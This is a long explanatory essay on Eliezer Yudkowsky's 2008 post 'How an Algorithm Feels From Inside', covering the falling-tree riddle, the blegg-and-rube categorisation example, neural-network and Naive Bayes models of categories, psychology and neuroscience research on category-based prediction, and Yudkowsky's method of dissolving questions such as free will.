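# "How an Algorithm Feels From Inside": Yudkowsky on questions that seem open after every fact is known

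## The falling tree and the question the essay asks

In *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, an essay from February 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky tries to explain why some questions still feel open after everyone involved knows the relevant facts. He starts with an argument he once watched about whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody is there to hear it. One person said that of course it does, like any other falling tree. The other asked how there could be a sound that no one hears. In Yudkowsky's telling, they disagreed even though both accepted that the tree existed and had fallen. Neither was raising the doubt associated with George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that things exist only while some mind perceives them.

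Yudkowsky is an American AI researcher and writer who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He published the essay on 11 February 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that he and the economist Robin Hanson had started in November 2006. According to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong, he founded that site in March 2009 as a forum on how to reason better and used his old posts as its first content. The LessWrong Wiki's index, *A Human's Guide to Words*, lists the essay as the tenth of twenty-eight posts in a series on how people misuse words and categories.

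People usually resolve the riddle by noticing that "sound" has two meanings. The first speaker talks as if it meant vibrations in the air, and the second as if it meant an experience of hearing. Once these are separated, both can agree that the fall produced vibrations and that nobody had the experience, so they have only the word left to disagree about. Yudkowsky thinks this analysis is essentially correct and takes it as a premise. He asks why anyone gets into the argument in the first place.

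### Where the riddle comes from

In *If a tree falls*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Zimmer (2005) traced the question as far back as the June 1883 issue of *The Chautauquan*, an American magazine. A reader had asked whether a tree falling on an island with no human beings would make any sound. The magazine answered no, because sound is "the sensation excited in the ear" when air or some other medium moves. Berkeley did not write the question; Zimmer found that his *Treatise* of 1710 mentions trees in a park and trees in a garden with nobody by to perceive them, but not the sound of one falling.

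*Scientific American* gave the same answer in April 1884 and the opposite one in July 1905, when it told a reader that sound "consists in reality of pulsations" and that the tree makes the same noise whether or not anyone is near. The physical facts were the same in both years. The 1884 reply is odder, because the magazine called sound a vibration and granted that the falling tree would make the air vibrate, but still concluded that there would be no sound without ears.

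Reference works have often started with the 1883 version, but the question was in print at least 30 years earlier. Lighter (2020), in *If a tree falls*, a later message to the same list, found a Vermont newspaper of 23 June 1853 that reported a village debating club had taken up the question "If a tree falls, and no one hears it, does it make a noise?", with three speakers named on each side. Lighter also found a Pennsylvania newspaper of 1866 that attributed the answer no to "philosophy", and Garson O'Toole, another member of the list, added examples from 1872 and 1876. Of the answers these searchers quote, the one in the 1883 exchange is the earliest to give a definition of sound as its reason.

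The two meanings of "sound" are older than the essay. In a 1713 dialogue by Berkeley, one speaker distinguishes sound as we perceive it from sound as motion in the air. The other replies that real sounds might then be seen or felt, but never heard.

The material for the usual analysis had been around for three centuries, but people kept arguing, even on the dialect list. When Fred Shapiro asked there in 2005 where the riddle came from, Duane Campbell called it a trick on people who don't know how language works, not a philosophical conundrum, and gave the two meanings. Shapiro replied with a passage about Berkeley from a history of philosophy.

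### What kind of mind would go on arguing?

Yudkowsky borrows a rule from research on heuristics and biases, the branch of psychology that studies systematic errors of judgement. The rule is that we can often learn more about how a mind works from its mistakes than from its correct answers. He counts a heated dispute over the tree as a mistake and asks what design of mind would make it. He takes nothing else from that literature and cites no experiment on how people argue about words. His evidence that they argue this way is an anecdote and the expectation that readers will recognise it.

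The next day he wrote the argument out at length in *Disputing Definitions*. Albert says that the crash sends vibrations through the ground and the air, and asks whether Barry thinks the tree violates conservation of energy once people leave. Barry says that nobody hears anything if there is no nervous system in the forest. They insult each other. Each then claims to be right "by definition" and finds support in Merriam-Webster, where Albert cites a definition of sound as pressure waves and Barry cites one of sound as a sensation. They never disagree about what happens in the forest, yet they don't feel that they agree.

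Yudkowsky suggests that each man stop using the word "sound" and either describe the event in plainer terms or coin a new word. The two can then agree that the tree makes an "alberzle" but not a "bargulum", and the conversation moves on. He says this will end a substantial fraction of such disputes, though not all.

That post also shows how much of a real quarrel has other causes. Barry may have had a motive for rejecting Albert's conclusion, or he may pick holes in arguments by reflex and then get stuck defending the position he ends up in. After the insults, neither man can back down without losing face. An account of the mind's categories won't explain any of that. The essay addresses only the sense, inside one person's head, that there is still something to be right about. If that sense is real, it should also occur in someone who is alone and has no opponent to beat, as in the essay's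 main example.

### The blegg factory

The example comes from *Disguised Queries*, two posts earlier in the series. A new factory worker has to sort objects from a conveyor belt into two bins. Susan the Senior Sorter explains that the blue egg-shaped ones are "bleggs" and the red cubes are "rubes". The worker soon notices that bleggs are also furred, opaque and slightly flexible, while rubes are smooth, hard and a little translucent.

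Then a purple egg comes along. It isn't blue, so by Susan's definition it can't be a blegg. But it is furred, flexible and opaque, and the worker has already thought of it as a strangely coloured blegg. Susan agrees and sends it to the blegg bin, since a few colour defects are to be expected.

The worker asks why anyone sorts these objects. Susan first gives the circular answer that they would otherwise be all mixed up, then reveals that there is vanadium ore inside the bleggs and palladium inside the rubes, and that industry has uses for both metals. The factory has a scanner for objects that are especially hard to classify. The worker now seems to have found the true definition of a blegg as whatever contains vanadium, with colour and fur only as clues.

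Susan undermines this too by explaining that about 98% of the ordinary blue, furred, flexible, opaque eggs contain vanadium, while the other 2% contain palladium. Vanadium is found in 95% of purple eggs and 92% of hard ones. In the dark, almost all bleggs glow faintly and almost all rubes don't. The eggs that contain palladium are about as likely to glow as the rest.

Suppose the worker is holding one of the 2% of blue, egg-shaped objects that contain palladium. If the job is to choose a bin, the object goes with the rubes, because the bin depends only on the metal. If the job is to guess whether it will glow, the worker should judge by its appearance and treat it as a blegg. "Is it a blegg?" therefore has no single useful answer. Yudkowsky uses the term "disguised query" for the practical question behind it.

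Yudkowsky also gives an example from outside the factory, the question of whether atheism is a "religion". He suspects that people who say it is really want to claim that atheists reason no better than believers, or are no less likely to cause violence. Those are claims about people, and looking up "religion" in a dictionary doesn't test them. He says nobody would have a reason to care about a question about a category if it didn't stand in for some query.

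*How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* continues the story. The worker has felt the palladium egg's fur, bent its shell, seen that it is opaque, and watched it glow with the lights off. The worker now knows the value of every observable, meaning every feature that someone can check directly. The worker also knows which bin to use and has nothing left to predict. By the earlier post's rule, there is no longer any reason to care whether the egg is a blegg, yet a person in this position may still wonder whether it *really* is one. This is a leftover question, one that still feels open after every observable fact bearing on it is known.

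The tree fits the same pattern. Vibrations and hearing nearly always occur together, so in ordinary life the word "sound" covers both. In the empty forest there are vibrations without hearing, much as the 2% have a blegg's looks without its metal. Someone can know both facts about the forest and still feel that the riddle is unanswered.

The factory example is simpler than real cases because Yudkowsky stipulates the complete list of observables. A sorter in a real factory could weigh the egg or saw it in half, and "is it a blegg?" might then turn out to stand for a query that nobody had thought of. Yudkowsky's wording allows for this, since he says the worker has checked every observable *introduced*. Outside the story, someone who calls a question leftover is also claiming that there are no more observables to check, and that claim can be wrong.

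### The green cup

Yudkowsky's explanation is that the mind doing the sorting has a unit for the category itself, in addition to the features. This unit, which he puts at the centre of a network diagram drawn the day before in *Neural Categories*, can stay unsettled when all the features are settled. The worker thinks "is this a blegg?", which seems to be a question about the egg, rather than "should my blegg unit be active?", just as a person looking at a wall doesn't think about a numbered neuron in the visual cortex. People can't see their own neural wiring by introspection, which is why, Yudkowsky remarks, the ancient Greeks did not invent computational neuroscience.

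He compares this to looking at a green cup. You see a picture that your visual cortex has reconstructed, he says, but you think that the cup is green, not that the picture is. Intuitions about categories also seem like facts about the world, with no sign that a mind has produced them. So the two people arguing about the tree don't think they are arguing over whether to apply a category. To them, it seems that the tree either makes a sound or doesn't.

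Some philosophers of perception would object to this picture. They hold that a person sees the cup itself, by means of whatever the visual cortex does, and that there is no inner image to look at. The argument holds even if they are right, because it requires only that we do not experience the brain's work *as* work.

Yudkowsky also uses this to explain why people are so hard to talk out of such questions. They may accept that their minds are fallible, but they don't see an intuition as something their minds produced. If someone tells them that their habits of sorting have misfired, they compare this theory with what they take to be a plain view of the facts, and they reject it. The two-meanings answer runs into the same trouble, because it is about a word and the person hearing it feels that the issue is about what happened in the forest. Yudkowsky even says of the dispute over Pluto that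 "it depends on how you define 'planet'" is itself the reply of a mind with an extra category to define, and that a mind without one would feel there was nothing left to ask.

The essay doesn't name this mistake, but Yudkowsky did a month later in *Mind Projection Fallacy*, posted on 11 March 2008. He took the term from the physicist E. T. Jaynes and counted the argument over the meaning of "sound" as an instance. His first illustration is the old science-fiction magazine cover on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably treated attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, like her height, and so assumed the monster would want her without ever deciding that aliens share human tastes.

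Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, made a more specialised objection. People who use statistics talk of "random" variables as if randomness were a property of things, like mass, when in his view it describes what the observer doesn't know. This sort of reasoning had bothered him for forty years before he saw, in late 1987, that his examples were all the same error. He distinguished two forms of it. People take their own imaginings for real properties of nature, or they take their own ignorance for a sign that nature is undetermined. He aimed the second charge at the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum theory, a far more contentious matter than falling trees. Yudkowsky's argument about the tree depends only on the first form, in which a person mistakes a category of their own for a fact about the egg or the forest.

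Jaynes also explained the first form, calling it the oldest of all devices for dealing with one's ignorance. His example was early peoples who attributed the weather to gods because they did not know what caused it. Ignorance cannot explain the case of the palladium egg, where the worker knows everything there is to know and still wonders.

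## How a category can leave a question over

If ignorance can't explain why the worker still wonders about the palladium egg, the way the worker sorts objects may explain it. *Neural Categories* compares two ways of wiring a small network to guess an object's unseen features from the ones already seen. For simplicity, Yudkowsky omits flexibility and opacity and keeps five observables: colour, shape, texture, glow and interior. Each has its own unit, whose activation is positive for the blegg version of the feature and negative for the rube version.

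### Two ways to wire five features

Network 1 can be drawn as a pentagon with a five-pointed star inside it. The corners are five units, and the lines are ten links that join every unit to every other. The links get their strengths from Hebb's rule, one of the first rules proposed for training a neural network, which strengthens the link between two units when they are often active together. After the network has been trained on enough bleggs and rubes, activity in the blue unit pushes the furred unit towards activation, furred does the same to vanadium, and so on for every pair in both directions.

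The next object is a furred, reddish-purple egg, which Yudkowsky gives a colour activation of −2/3. Nobody has switched off the light to see whether it glows, or looked inside. The units for colour, shape and texture are clamped, meaning that they stay fixed at the observed values. If, for simplicity, every link has a strength of 1, the glow unit receives −2/3 + 1 + 1 = 4/3 from the clamped units and turns positive, as does the interior unit. These two units then raise each other's activation until the network reaches a stable state with both strongly positive, which amounts to a prediction that the egg glows and contains vanadium. The network makes this prediction without a unit for "blegg".

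Network 2 has a sixth unit in the middle, linked to each of the other five, which have no links to one another. Activation flows from the clamped units into the central unit, then out to the units that nobody has observed yet.

Yudkowsky prefers Network 2 for several reasons. Network 1 can oscillate, behave chaotically or take a long time to settle, which is dangerous if the object is a tiger. Network 2 needs only one pass in and out, which matters if neurons run at only about 20 cycles a second. Network 1 also counts evidence twice. A suspicion that the egg glows strengthens the suspicion that it contains vanadium, which in turn strengthens the first suspicion without any new evidence. Network 1 also needs n(n − 1)/2 links for n observables, while Network 2 needs n. For a hundred observables, that is 4,950 links against 100.

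Network 1's extra links let it represent some patterns that Network 2 can't. Suppose red objects never glow, but red furred ones are otherwise like bleggs. Network 1 can represent this with a strong negative link between colour and glow, plus stronger positive links from texture to everything else. Network 2 can't, because it has no direct link between colour and glow. Other patterns would require extra units in either network. For example, sea-blue and spheroid might each indicate vanadium when found alone but always indicate palladium when found together.

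Yudkowsky guesses that the brain is closer to Network 2, though he says neither network is biologically realistic. He thinks that if sea-blue objects never glowed, you might notice when someone showed you twenty of them together and turned off the light, but probably not when they were scattered among a hundred other objects. The research on this is mixed. Papadopoulos, Hayes and Newell (2010), in *Noncategorical approaches to feature prediction with uncertain categories*, cite work in which people who were classifying objects missed such correlations within a category, and other work in which people picked them up after long practice or when the task was to predict a missing feature.

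### The central unit in numbers

In the comments under *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, Yudkowsky remarked that Network 2 with logistic units is exactly equivalent to Naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent once you know the category. If you know that an object is a blegg, learning that it is blue doesn't change how likely it is to be furred. This doesn't require bleggness to cause the blue color and the fur, and Yudkowsky says there may be nothing in the world that corresponds to bleggness.

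A logistic unit adds up its weighted inputs and turns the total, x, into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−x). If each weight is the logarithm of how strongly a feature favours one category over the other, adding the weights is the same as multiplying the odds, and the unit's output is the probability that the object is a blegg.

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from Yudkowsky. Bleggs and rubes are equally common. Colour, shape, texture and glow each take the typical value for their category 95% of the time, and interior does 98% of the time. An egg shape therefore favours blegg by 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, and a palladium interior favours rube by 49 to 1. Purple is equally common in both categories, so it doesn't change the odds.

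| Observable | Blue, furred, glowing egg with palladium | Purple, furred, dark egg with palladium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | × 19 | × 1 |
| Shape | × 19 | × 19 |
| Texture | × 19 | × 19 |
| Glow | × 19 | ÷ 19 |
| Interior | ÷ 49 | ÷ 49 |
| Odds for blegg | 19⁴/49, about 2,660 | 19/49, about 0.39 |
| Probability of blegg | about 0.9996 | about 0.28 |

The central unit is useful for prediction while some observables are still unknown. Before anyone opens the blue egg, the network gives it a 98% chance of containing vanadium, which is the figure Susan quoted. If the worker finds palladium before switching off the light, the chance of a glow falls only from about 95.0% to 94.4%, which matches her statement that these eggs glow about as often as the rest. Once the worker has checked all five observables, nothing is left to predict, but the central unit still has a value of 0.9996 for one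 egg and 0.28 for the other.

The first of those values is awkward for the essay. Yudkowsky describes the central unit as one "whose activation can still vary" after all the observables are known. On the Naive Bayes reading it can't, because the five clamped observables and the fixed weights determine it completely. His main example, the blue egg with palladium, comes out as a blegg at 0.9996, which is too close to certain to illustrate an open question well.

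The weights can vary, though. The blue egg would come out at even odds only if palladium favoured rube by about 130,000 to 1, and a worker who thinks the metal is what *makes* something a blegg is in effect using an even larger weight. The falling tree is easier to fit. If vibrations and hearing are equally good signs of a sound, a tree that produces only one of them scores exactly 0.5. Albert gets a confident yes because he puts nearly all the weight on vibrations, while Barry gets a confident no because he puts it on hearing. In Yudkowsky's terms, they disagree about how to wire up the central unit.

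### A link from the word

Two days after the essay, in *Feel the Meaning*, Yudkowsky imagined another input to the central unit, a direct connection from the unit that recognises the spoken syllable "blegg". He again argues from speed. Someone who hears "Tiger!" and stops to work out which concept the speaker associates with those sounds won't live long, so hearing the word should activate the concept without extra steps. A worker also uses this connection to speak, such as when he sees a blue egg and shouts "Blegg!" to Susan.

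Yudkowsky says the link is so direct that the word and the concept feel like nearly the same thing, and the meaning seems to belong to the word itself. A new worker who sees Susan point and say "Blegg!" wonders what "blegg" means, not what mental category Susan associates with that noise. Similarly, Albert points out that a computer stores a recording as a "sound file" with no listener present. He takes this as evidence about what "sound" really means, as if meaning were a property of the word the way colour is a property of an apple.

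This also helps with the awkward 0.9996. The word "rube" is not one of the egg's five observables, so Susan could still shift the central unit by calling the egg a rube after the worker has checked everything about it. In that sense the unit really is free to vary, though Yudkowsky doesn't draw this conclusion himself.

Yudkowsky allows that people may separate a word from its meaning when they learn a new language. A commenter learning Japanese went further and reported that the feeling disappears with deliberate effort. Words like "omiyage" have no English synonym, so the commenter had to ask what gives them their meaning for Japanese speakers, and had started to hear English words the same way.

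### Do people predict through a category?

Psychologists have studied how people guess a thing's missing feature when they aren't sure of its category, a question close to the choice between the two networks. John Anderson's 1991 "rational model" gives the same answer as Network 2 would with a graded central unit. It multiplies the probability of the feature within each category by the probability of that category, then adds the results.

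Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross published the best-known evidence against this in 1994. *Implicit and Explicit Processes in Category-Based Induction* (Chen, Ross and Murphy, 2014) describes the design. People saw geometric figures supposedly drawn by different children. They learned one feature of a new drawing, such as its shading, then predicted its shape and rated how likely they were to be right. The work of a second child, who was less likely to have made the new drawing, raised the chance that the predicted shape was correct in the "increasing" condition but made no difference in the "neutral" condition. Anyone who took both children into account should have given higher ratings in the increasing condition. Murphy and Ross ran several experiments of this kind and found no difference in the ratings.

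A finding of no difference is weak evidence, so Murphy and Ross changed the method in *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction* (2010) so that each answer would show how the person had reached it. Murphy, Chen and Ross give an example in *Reasoning with uncertain categories* (2012). Federico has drawn seven squares, four striped and three black. Cyrus has drawn four squares, and including them makes black the better guess for a new square. Participants put the chance that Federico drew the new square at around 65%, but only 30% of their colour predictions took both children into account. Of the 47 participants, seven consistently took both children into account and 22 consistently relied on the likelier child alone.

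A small change to the question, asking people to first write down a probability for every child, led them to use both in 87% of their predictions. In a later comparison, 48 people were randomly assigned to one form of the question or the other, and the share was 34% without this step and 69% with it.

Most of these people behaved as if the central unit had gone fully to one side. *Neural Categories* describes the brain as deciding "once and for all" that Socrates is human and inferring from there that he is mortal, which fits their behavior better than the Naive Bayes arithmetic does.

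Papadopoulos and colleagues doubted that the people in the 1994 study had used categories. In three of its experiments, people would have made the same predictions whether they relied on the most likely child or ignored the children and looked only at which features went together. Papadopoulos and colleagues built displays in which each method led to a different answer. In one, Peter had drawn most of the squares, and his most common colour was aqua. Weighting Peter and Chris by their likelihoods gave purple 0.36 and aqua 0.34. Five of the ten squares on the page were red, so someone who ignored the children would predict red. Twenty-five students did eight problems of this kind, and 97% of their predictions matched the method that ignored the children. The most likely child and the weighted sum each accounted for 1.5%.

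That looks much more like Network 1, which links features directly. But it is hard to reconcile with the Federico result, because counting squares across all the children there also leads to black, and most people didn't say black. It isn't obvious why the results of such similar tasks differed so much.

In the displays with Peter and Chris, the drawings stayed in view and nobody had to learn the categories beforehand, whereas the factory worker has had practice at sorting. Griffiths, Hayes and Newell (2012), in *Feature-based versus category-based induction with uncertain categories*, found that people still relied on features when the categories were made more coherent, but shifted towards using categories when they were first trained to classify the objects. Of these experiments, this one is closest to Yudkowsky's story, and its result supports his account.

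Anderson's model, like Naive Bayes, assumes that features are independent within a category. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The uncompromising red of a Ferrari*, all the previous experiments had violated this assumption. In *Feature inference with uncertain categorization*, Konovalova and Le Mens (2018) tested the model under conditions where the assumption held. They used fictitious hormone levels in "mice" and "rats". People saw the level of one hormone and predicted the other without being told the species. Anderson's model now fitted better than two rivals. In ambiguous cases, people gave the value typical of one species or the other, not a value in between.

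Whether people combine categories also depends on how they respond. Chen and colleagues asked people to predict an object's motion, either by trying to catch it or by giving a verbal answer. People combined the categories much as a Bayesian model would when catching, but not when answering in words, which is also how people argue about whether an egg is "really" a blegg.

Nosofsky (2015), in *An Exemplar-Model Account of Feature Inference from Uncertain Categorizations*, offers a way to reconcile many of these findings. In his model, people compare a new object with examples they remember, and the category they infer becomes one more feature of the object. On this view there is still a unit for "blegg", but it has no special place at the centre.

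### A hub in the brain

Readers of *Neural Categories* later argued over the same choice as a question about brain anatomy. One commenter thought the cortex was more like a sparsely connected Network 1, in which "blegg" is just another part that can activate the rest. The commenter knew of no patch of "blegg neurons" whose loss would leave a person unable to connect a blegg's features. The commenter also thought the essay's picture of the brain reflected intuitions about neural networks that were common in 2008 and that researchers have since had to give up.

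Another reader defended the central unit with the example of a Coke can. If you see a sliver of the label and guess what a hidden part of the can looks like, you probably rely on the thought "this is a Coke can". But this reader agreed that direct links also exist. People know that a battered hot-pink Mercedes is an unusual sight without relying on a category of car. The reader also addressed the missing patch of neurons, saying that damage to the temporal lobes can do something like this in a condition called semantic dementia. The first commenter accepted the Coke can as a good case for Network 2.

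Semantic dementia is the original evidence for the "hub-and-spoke" account of word meaning, which Karalyn Patterson, Peter Nestor and Timothy Rogers set out in 2007. In it, the brain areas for sight, touch, taste and so on are the spokes, and the anterior (front) parts of the temporal lobes are a hub that binds their information into concepts. *Controlled Semantic Cognition* (2026) explains why a brain would need a hub. By shape alone, a pear is more like a light bulb than like an orange, so treating it as fruit requires combining its shape with its taste, smell and feel. As the hub wastes away in semantic dementia, patients may be unable to name an orange and may also no longer know to peel it.

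*Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology* (2025) traces the clinical picture to three patients whom Elizabeth Warrington described in 1975. They were losing their knowledge of objects and words, the specific before the general, while their memory for events was preserved.

In the hub, as in Network 2, information from separate features meets in one place. But the hub is one region that serves all concepts, while Network 2 has a unit for a single category. Patients lose the details of a concept before its general outline, which also seems to fit overlapping patterns of activity in the hub better than one unit for each concept. The evidence from patients therefore supports the existence of a meeting point, but it doesn't show that anything in the brain corresponds to the blegg unit.

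Researchers still disagree about the hub. Ordinary fMRI scans lose signal in this part of the brain, but *Mapping Contributions of the Anterior Temporal Semantic Hub* (2025) reports that improved scans show it responding to meaningful pictures, sounds and words. Recordings from inside the skull support this. However, *Networks for proper versus common name retrieval* (2025) points out that damage to the left side usually makes names hard to find but causes little loss of meaning. *Unifying Divergent Conceptions in Nonfluent/Agrammatic and Semantic Primary Progressive Aphasia* (2026) adds that damage is confined to one side only early in the disease, so studying patients can't settle whether the two sides have different functions. *Valence as principal dimension of the semantic space in primary progressive aphasia* (2025) suggests that the region binds only the concrete, sensory parts of a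 word's meaning.

The newest results are mixed. Gonzalez Alam, Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Continuous and Discrete Models of the Anterior Temporal Lobe*, found that connections to the rest of the brain mostly change gradually across the region, as expected of a graded hub, though some parts didn't fit this pattern. *GRASP* (2026), a study of electrical activity recorded at the scalp, predicted a peak over the hub whenever people retrieved the meaning of words related to food, the body or music, but found none. The researchers don't take this as a refutation, since their comparison didn't isolate the kind of processing the hub is supposed to do.

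### From an idle unit to a felt question

None of these studies tests the claim the essay depends on most, that a central unit with nothing left to predict *feels* like an open question. The prediction experiments each hide a feature and ask people to guess it, but in the situation Yudkowsky describes, every feature is already known. The brain studies are about how people store and lose knowledge. Yudkowsky supports the claim with his reader's own sense of wondering about the egg, which not every reader has. One commenter had always found the Pluto debate close to nonsensical, much as a mind built like Network 1 would.

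After a career studying categories, Murphy makes a similar observation in an interview, The MIT Press Reader's *How We Sort the World*. He says we often feel that settling a thing's category will answer every question about it, which would explain why people care so much about the category. His observation is not an experimental result, and it concerns what people expect from an answer more than whether they feel a question when they know all the features.

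A simple experiment could test Yudkowsky's explanation. One group would learn to sort bleggs from rubes, and another would learn to predict the objects' features without hearing the two names. Both groups would then see a palladium egg with every feature visible and be asked whether there is anything about it they still don't know. If he is right, the sorters should say yes more often.

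## How to dissolve a question, with free will as the example

In March 2008, a month after the essay, Yudkowsky turned his treatment of the falling tree into a general method. He begins *Dissolving the Question* by complaining that philosophers faced with a question try to answer it. Some define their terms first. Others argue that the question is meaningless because nothing observable depends on the answer. Yudkowsky thinks this is true of the tree, but that it doesn't explain why people still felt there was a question. If free will doesn't exist, he asks, what goes on inside the head of someone who thinks it does?

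For Yudkowsky, dissolving a question means explaining how a mind produces the feeling of a question, in enough detail that the feeling goes away.

### James, Carnap and Wittgenstein

William James began his 1907 lecture *What Pragmatism Means* with a story from a camping trip, where he returned from a walk to find everyone in "a ferocious metaphysical dispute". They had imagined a man circling a tree to see a squirrel on its trunk, while the squirrel kept moving so that the trunk was always between them. They agreed that the man goes round the tree, but disagreed about whether he goes round the squirrel. James said it depends on what you practically mean by going round. He goes round the squirrel if you mean passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if you mean passing in front of it, to its right, behind it and to its left. This satisfied most of the party, but one or two called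 it a "shuffling evasion" and said they meant plain English "round". Yudkowsky wants to explain why people like them still feel the question is open after James has answered it.

In *The Elimination of Metaphysics Through Logical Analysis of Language* (1932), Rudolf Carnap called sentences "pseudo-statements" if no experience could bear on them. He thought people keep producing them because metaphysics expresses an attitude to life, though art does this better, and he called metaphysicians "musicians without musical ability". This gives people a motive for writing metaphysics, but it doesn't explain why a particular question seems to have an answer.

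Ludwig Wittgenstein's aim was closer to Yudkowsky's. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he wanted clarity so complete that "the philosophical problems should completely disappear", and he thought these problems arose because language misleads us. He proposed looking at how people ordinarily use the words, whereas Yudkowsky wants a description of the process in the head, ideally one that a programmer could follow.

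### The procedure

Yudkowsky doesn't number his steps. Put together from *Dissolving the Question* and *Taboo Your Words*, a post from February 2008, they come to this:

1. List what each side expects to observe. If Albert and Barry expect different results from a microphone left in the forest, they disagree about a fact and should go and check. There is no point in studying their minds until they have ruled this out.

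2. Replace the disputed word with what it stands for. Yudkowsky named this after Taboo, a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. Albert and Barry stop contradicting each other once they give up the word "sound". The swap can also expose a real dispute that a shared word was hiding. Both men might call Socrates "human" when Albert means that hemlock will kill him and Barry means that it won't. If the replacement causes trouble too, replace it in turn. "Vibrations" can give way to "pressure waves", and "wave" to the wave equation.

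3. If no difference in expectation remains, describe the mental process that produces the question. The first two steps show that there is nothing left to disagree about, but they don't explain why it seemed otherwise.

4. Check that each piece of the description is itself clear. An explanation of free will that includes the step "and then the self decides" has only moved the confusion somewhere else.

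5. Look for any remaining sense of a question. Yudkowsky says that even vague dissatisfaction means the job isn't finished. It is easy to miss after winning an argument, when admitting to a gap feels like giving the other side a point.

The third step is much harder than the others, and Yudkowsky warns against the easier substitute of explaining *that* or *why* a confusion exists without explaining *how*. In a bad example he makes up, people who called an argument meaningless once looked as if they were conceding it and lost status, so now we have an instinct to argue about the meanings of words. Even if this were true, it would fit every verbal dispute equally well, so it can't explain why people argue about a tree that falls with nobody listening but not about one that falls in front of a crowd. The network with a central unit can explain this, because only the first tree gives that unit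 conflicting evidence.

### Free will

Yudkowsky ended the post by setting free will as homework. He asked readers for a "stack trace" of the debate, a programmer's term for the list of steps a program was in the middle of when something went wrong. He called free will one of the easier problems and published his own answer in June 2008.

Yudkowsky's usual example is a person who hesitates for a long time outside a burning orphanage, then runs in and carries out a toddler. A determinist, who thinks that the past and the laws of physics fix everything that happens, expects to see the same things as a believer in free will. Yudkowsky advises both to stop using the phrase "free will", along with "choose", "decide" and "responsible". The believer will probably then say that the rescuer *could* have stayed outside, so Yudkowsky next examines what "could" means.

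*Possibility and Could-ness* compares the mind to a planner, one of the earliest kinds of AI program. A planner has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, and it builds a collection of states that it has found a way to reach. If you know how to drive from San Jose to San Francisco and from there to Berkeley, you know a way to reach Berkeley. The actions have to count as reachable from the start, or the planner would have nothing to search. Yudkowsky thinks that the brain has an instinctive planner of this sort, and that we experience its "reachable" label as being able to do something.

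A small chess program shows why a planner needs such a label even when its output is fixed. Suppose White has a king on g6 and a rook on a1, Black has only a king on g8, and it is White's move. The program lists the 19 legal moves, tries each one on an internal board, scores 1 for checkmate and 0 for anything else, and plays the move with the highest score. Only moving the rook to a8 gives checkmate, so the program plays that every time. But until it has tried the moves and compared their scores, it can't pick out that move, and all 19 have the same status.

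So in one sense the program could have moved its rook to b1, because that move was on the list and the program would have played it if it had scored highest. It could not have moved its king to g7, because that would illegally put the two kings side by side. The program was never going to make either move, but "could" still marks a real difference between them.

Yudkowsky interprets a person's "I could" as "I could, if I wanted". In this sense, you could step off a cliff, even though it may be physically impossible that you will, because your brain will never come to want to.

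People also save time by using abstract reasoning to rule out many options at once, which Yudkowsky said the AI planners of 2008 didn't do well. His example is a puzzle about covering a board with dominoes. If the squares alternate between two colours, each domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement of dominoes can cover a board with unequal numbers of the two colours. Yudkowsky thinks that when people hear that physics is deterministic, they take it to mean that every action except one is impossible in this way, which clashes with their sense that they can take any of the actions they are considering.

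He traces other parts of the debate to other habits of thought. In *Thou Art Physics*, the habit is picturing "me" and "physics" as rival causes of the future, so that if physics determines something, I have no part in it. Nobody asks whether your hand picked up a cup or only your fingers and thumb did, because you can see that the hand is made of them. The same mistake is harder to notice with a person and physics, because you can't see that a person is made of atoms.

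*The Ultimate Source* addresses the feeling that something beyond all our motives makes the final choice. The rescuer might reason that she would have stayed out of the orphanage if she had needed to prevent a nuclear war next door. Her pity for the child didn't force her to go in, so she must have made an extra choice to act on it. Yudkowsky replies that any motive looks optional when you consider it alone, but her will is all of her motives together, including the way they combine.

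He also says that the feeling of freedom should occur when a person believes nothing would stop them from taking any of several actions, doesn't yet know which they will take, and is still weighing the consequences. It should be absent in a jail cell, or when a decision is so one-sided that there was never any doubt.

### Is this just compatibilism?

Compatibilists define free will so that it can exist in a deterministic world, and one could fairly say that Yudkowsky is simply one of them. "She could have, if she had wanted to" is close to an analysis that G. E. Moore gave in 1912. The computational side of Yudkowsky's account also has a precedent. In a paper headed "I can, but I won't", John McCarthy (2000), a founder of AI research, argued that useful robots would need free will similar to ours.

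A commenter on *The Ultimate Source* objected that nobody had ever doubted that people have free will in Yudkowsky's sense. Many philosophers doubt instead that people deserve blame for acting on desires they couldn't help having. Keith Lehrer's *Cans Without Ifs* (1968) gives a well-known counterexample to analyses like Moore's, in which a man can't bring himself to take a red sweet because it reminds him of blood. He could take it if he chose to, but he can't choose to. Yudkowsky's cliff example has the same structure. The condition "if I wanted" doesn't distinguish this man from someone who just isn't hungry.

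Yudkowsky has a good reply to the charge that he is only restating compatibilism. His account of the planner explains why so many people start out thinking that free will conflicts with determinism, which a definition that makes the two compatible doesn't do. He also goes further than most compatibilists, and calls his view "Requiredism" because he thinks choice and moral responsibility *require* determinism, at least in patches. You can't bring about what you want in a world where wanting has no reliable effects. Some of his readers suggested that people might be partly random machines, but this wouldn't affect the planner, since a chess program that broke ties by tossing a coin would still start from the same list of moves.

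Yudkowsky does less well on blame. Even if responsibility requires determinism, it doesn't follow that anyone deserves to be punished. Two people could accept everything he says about planning and still disagree about whether a murderer deserves to suffer. Theirs is a moral disagreement rather than a leftover question, since they might well vote for different prison sentences, and his account of "could" doesn't resolve it.

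The explanation is also unfinished by Yudkowsky's own standard. A chess program gets its list of moves from the rules of chess, but he doesn't explain how a brain draws up its list of options, which is an important part of the description.

### Byrnes's rival account

Steven Byrnes, a physicist and AI researcher, thinks explanations like this leave out the most relevant part. In *[Intuitive self-models] 3. The Active Self*, from a 2024 series about how people picture their own minds, he first gives his usual short speech on free will, which is much like Yudkowsky's. In a footnote he says he has probably read versions of it by Yudkowsky and others. Then he asks why people so strongly resist the idea that any mechanism could determine their decisions.

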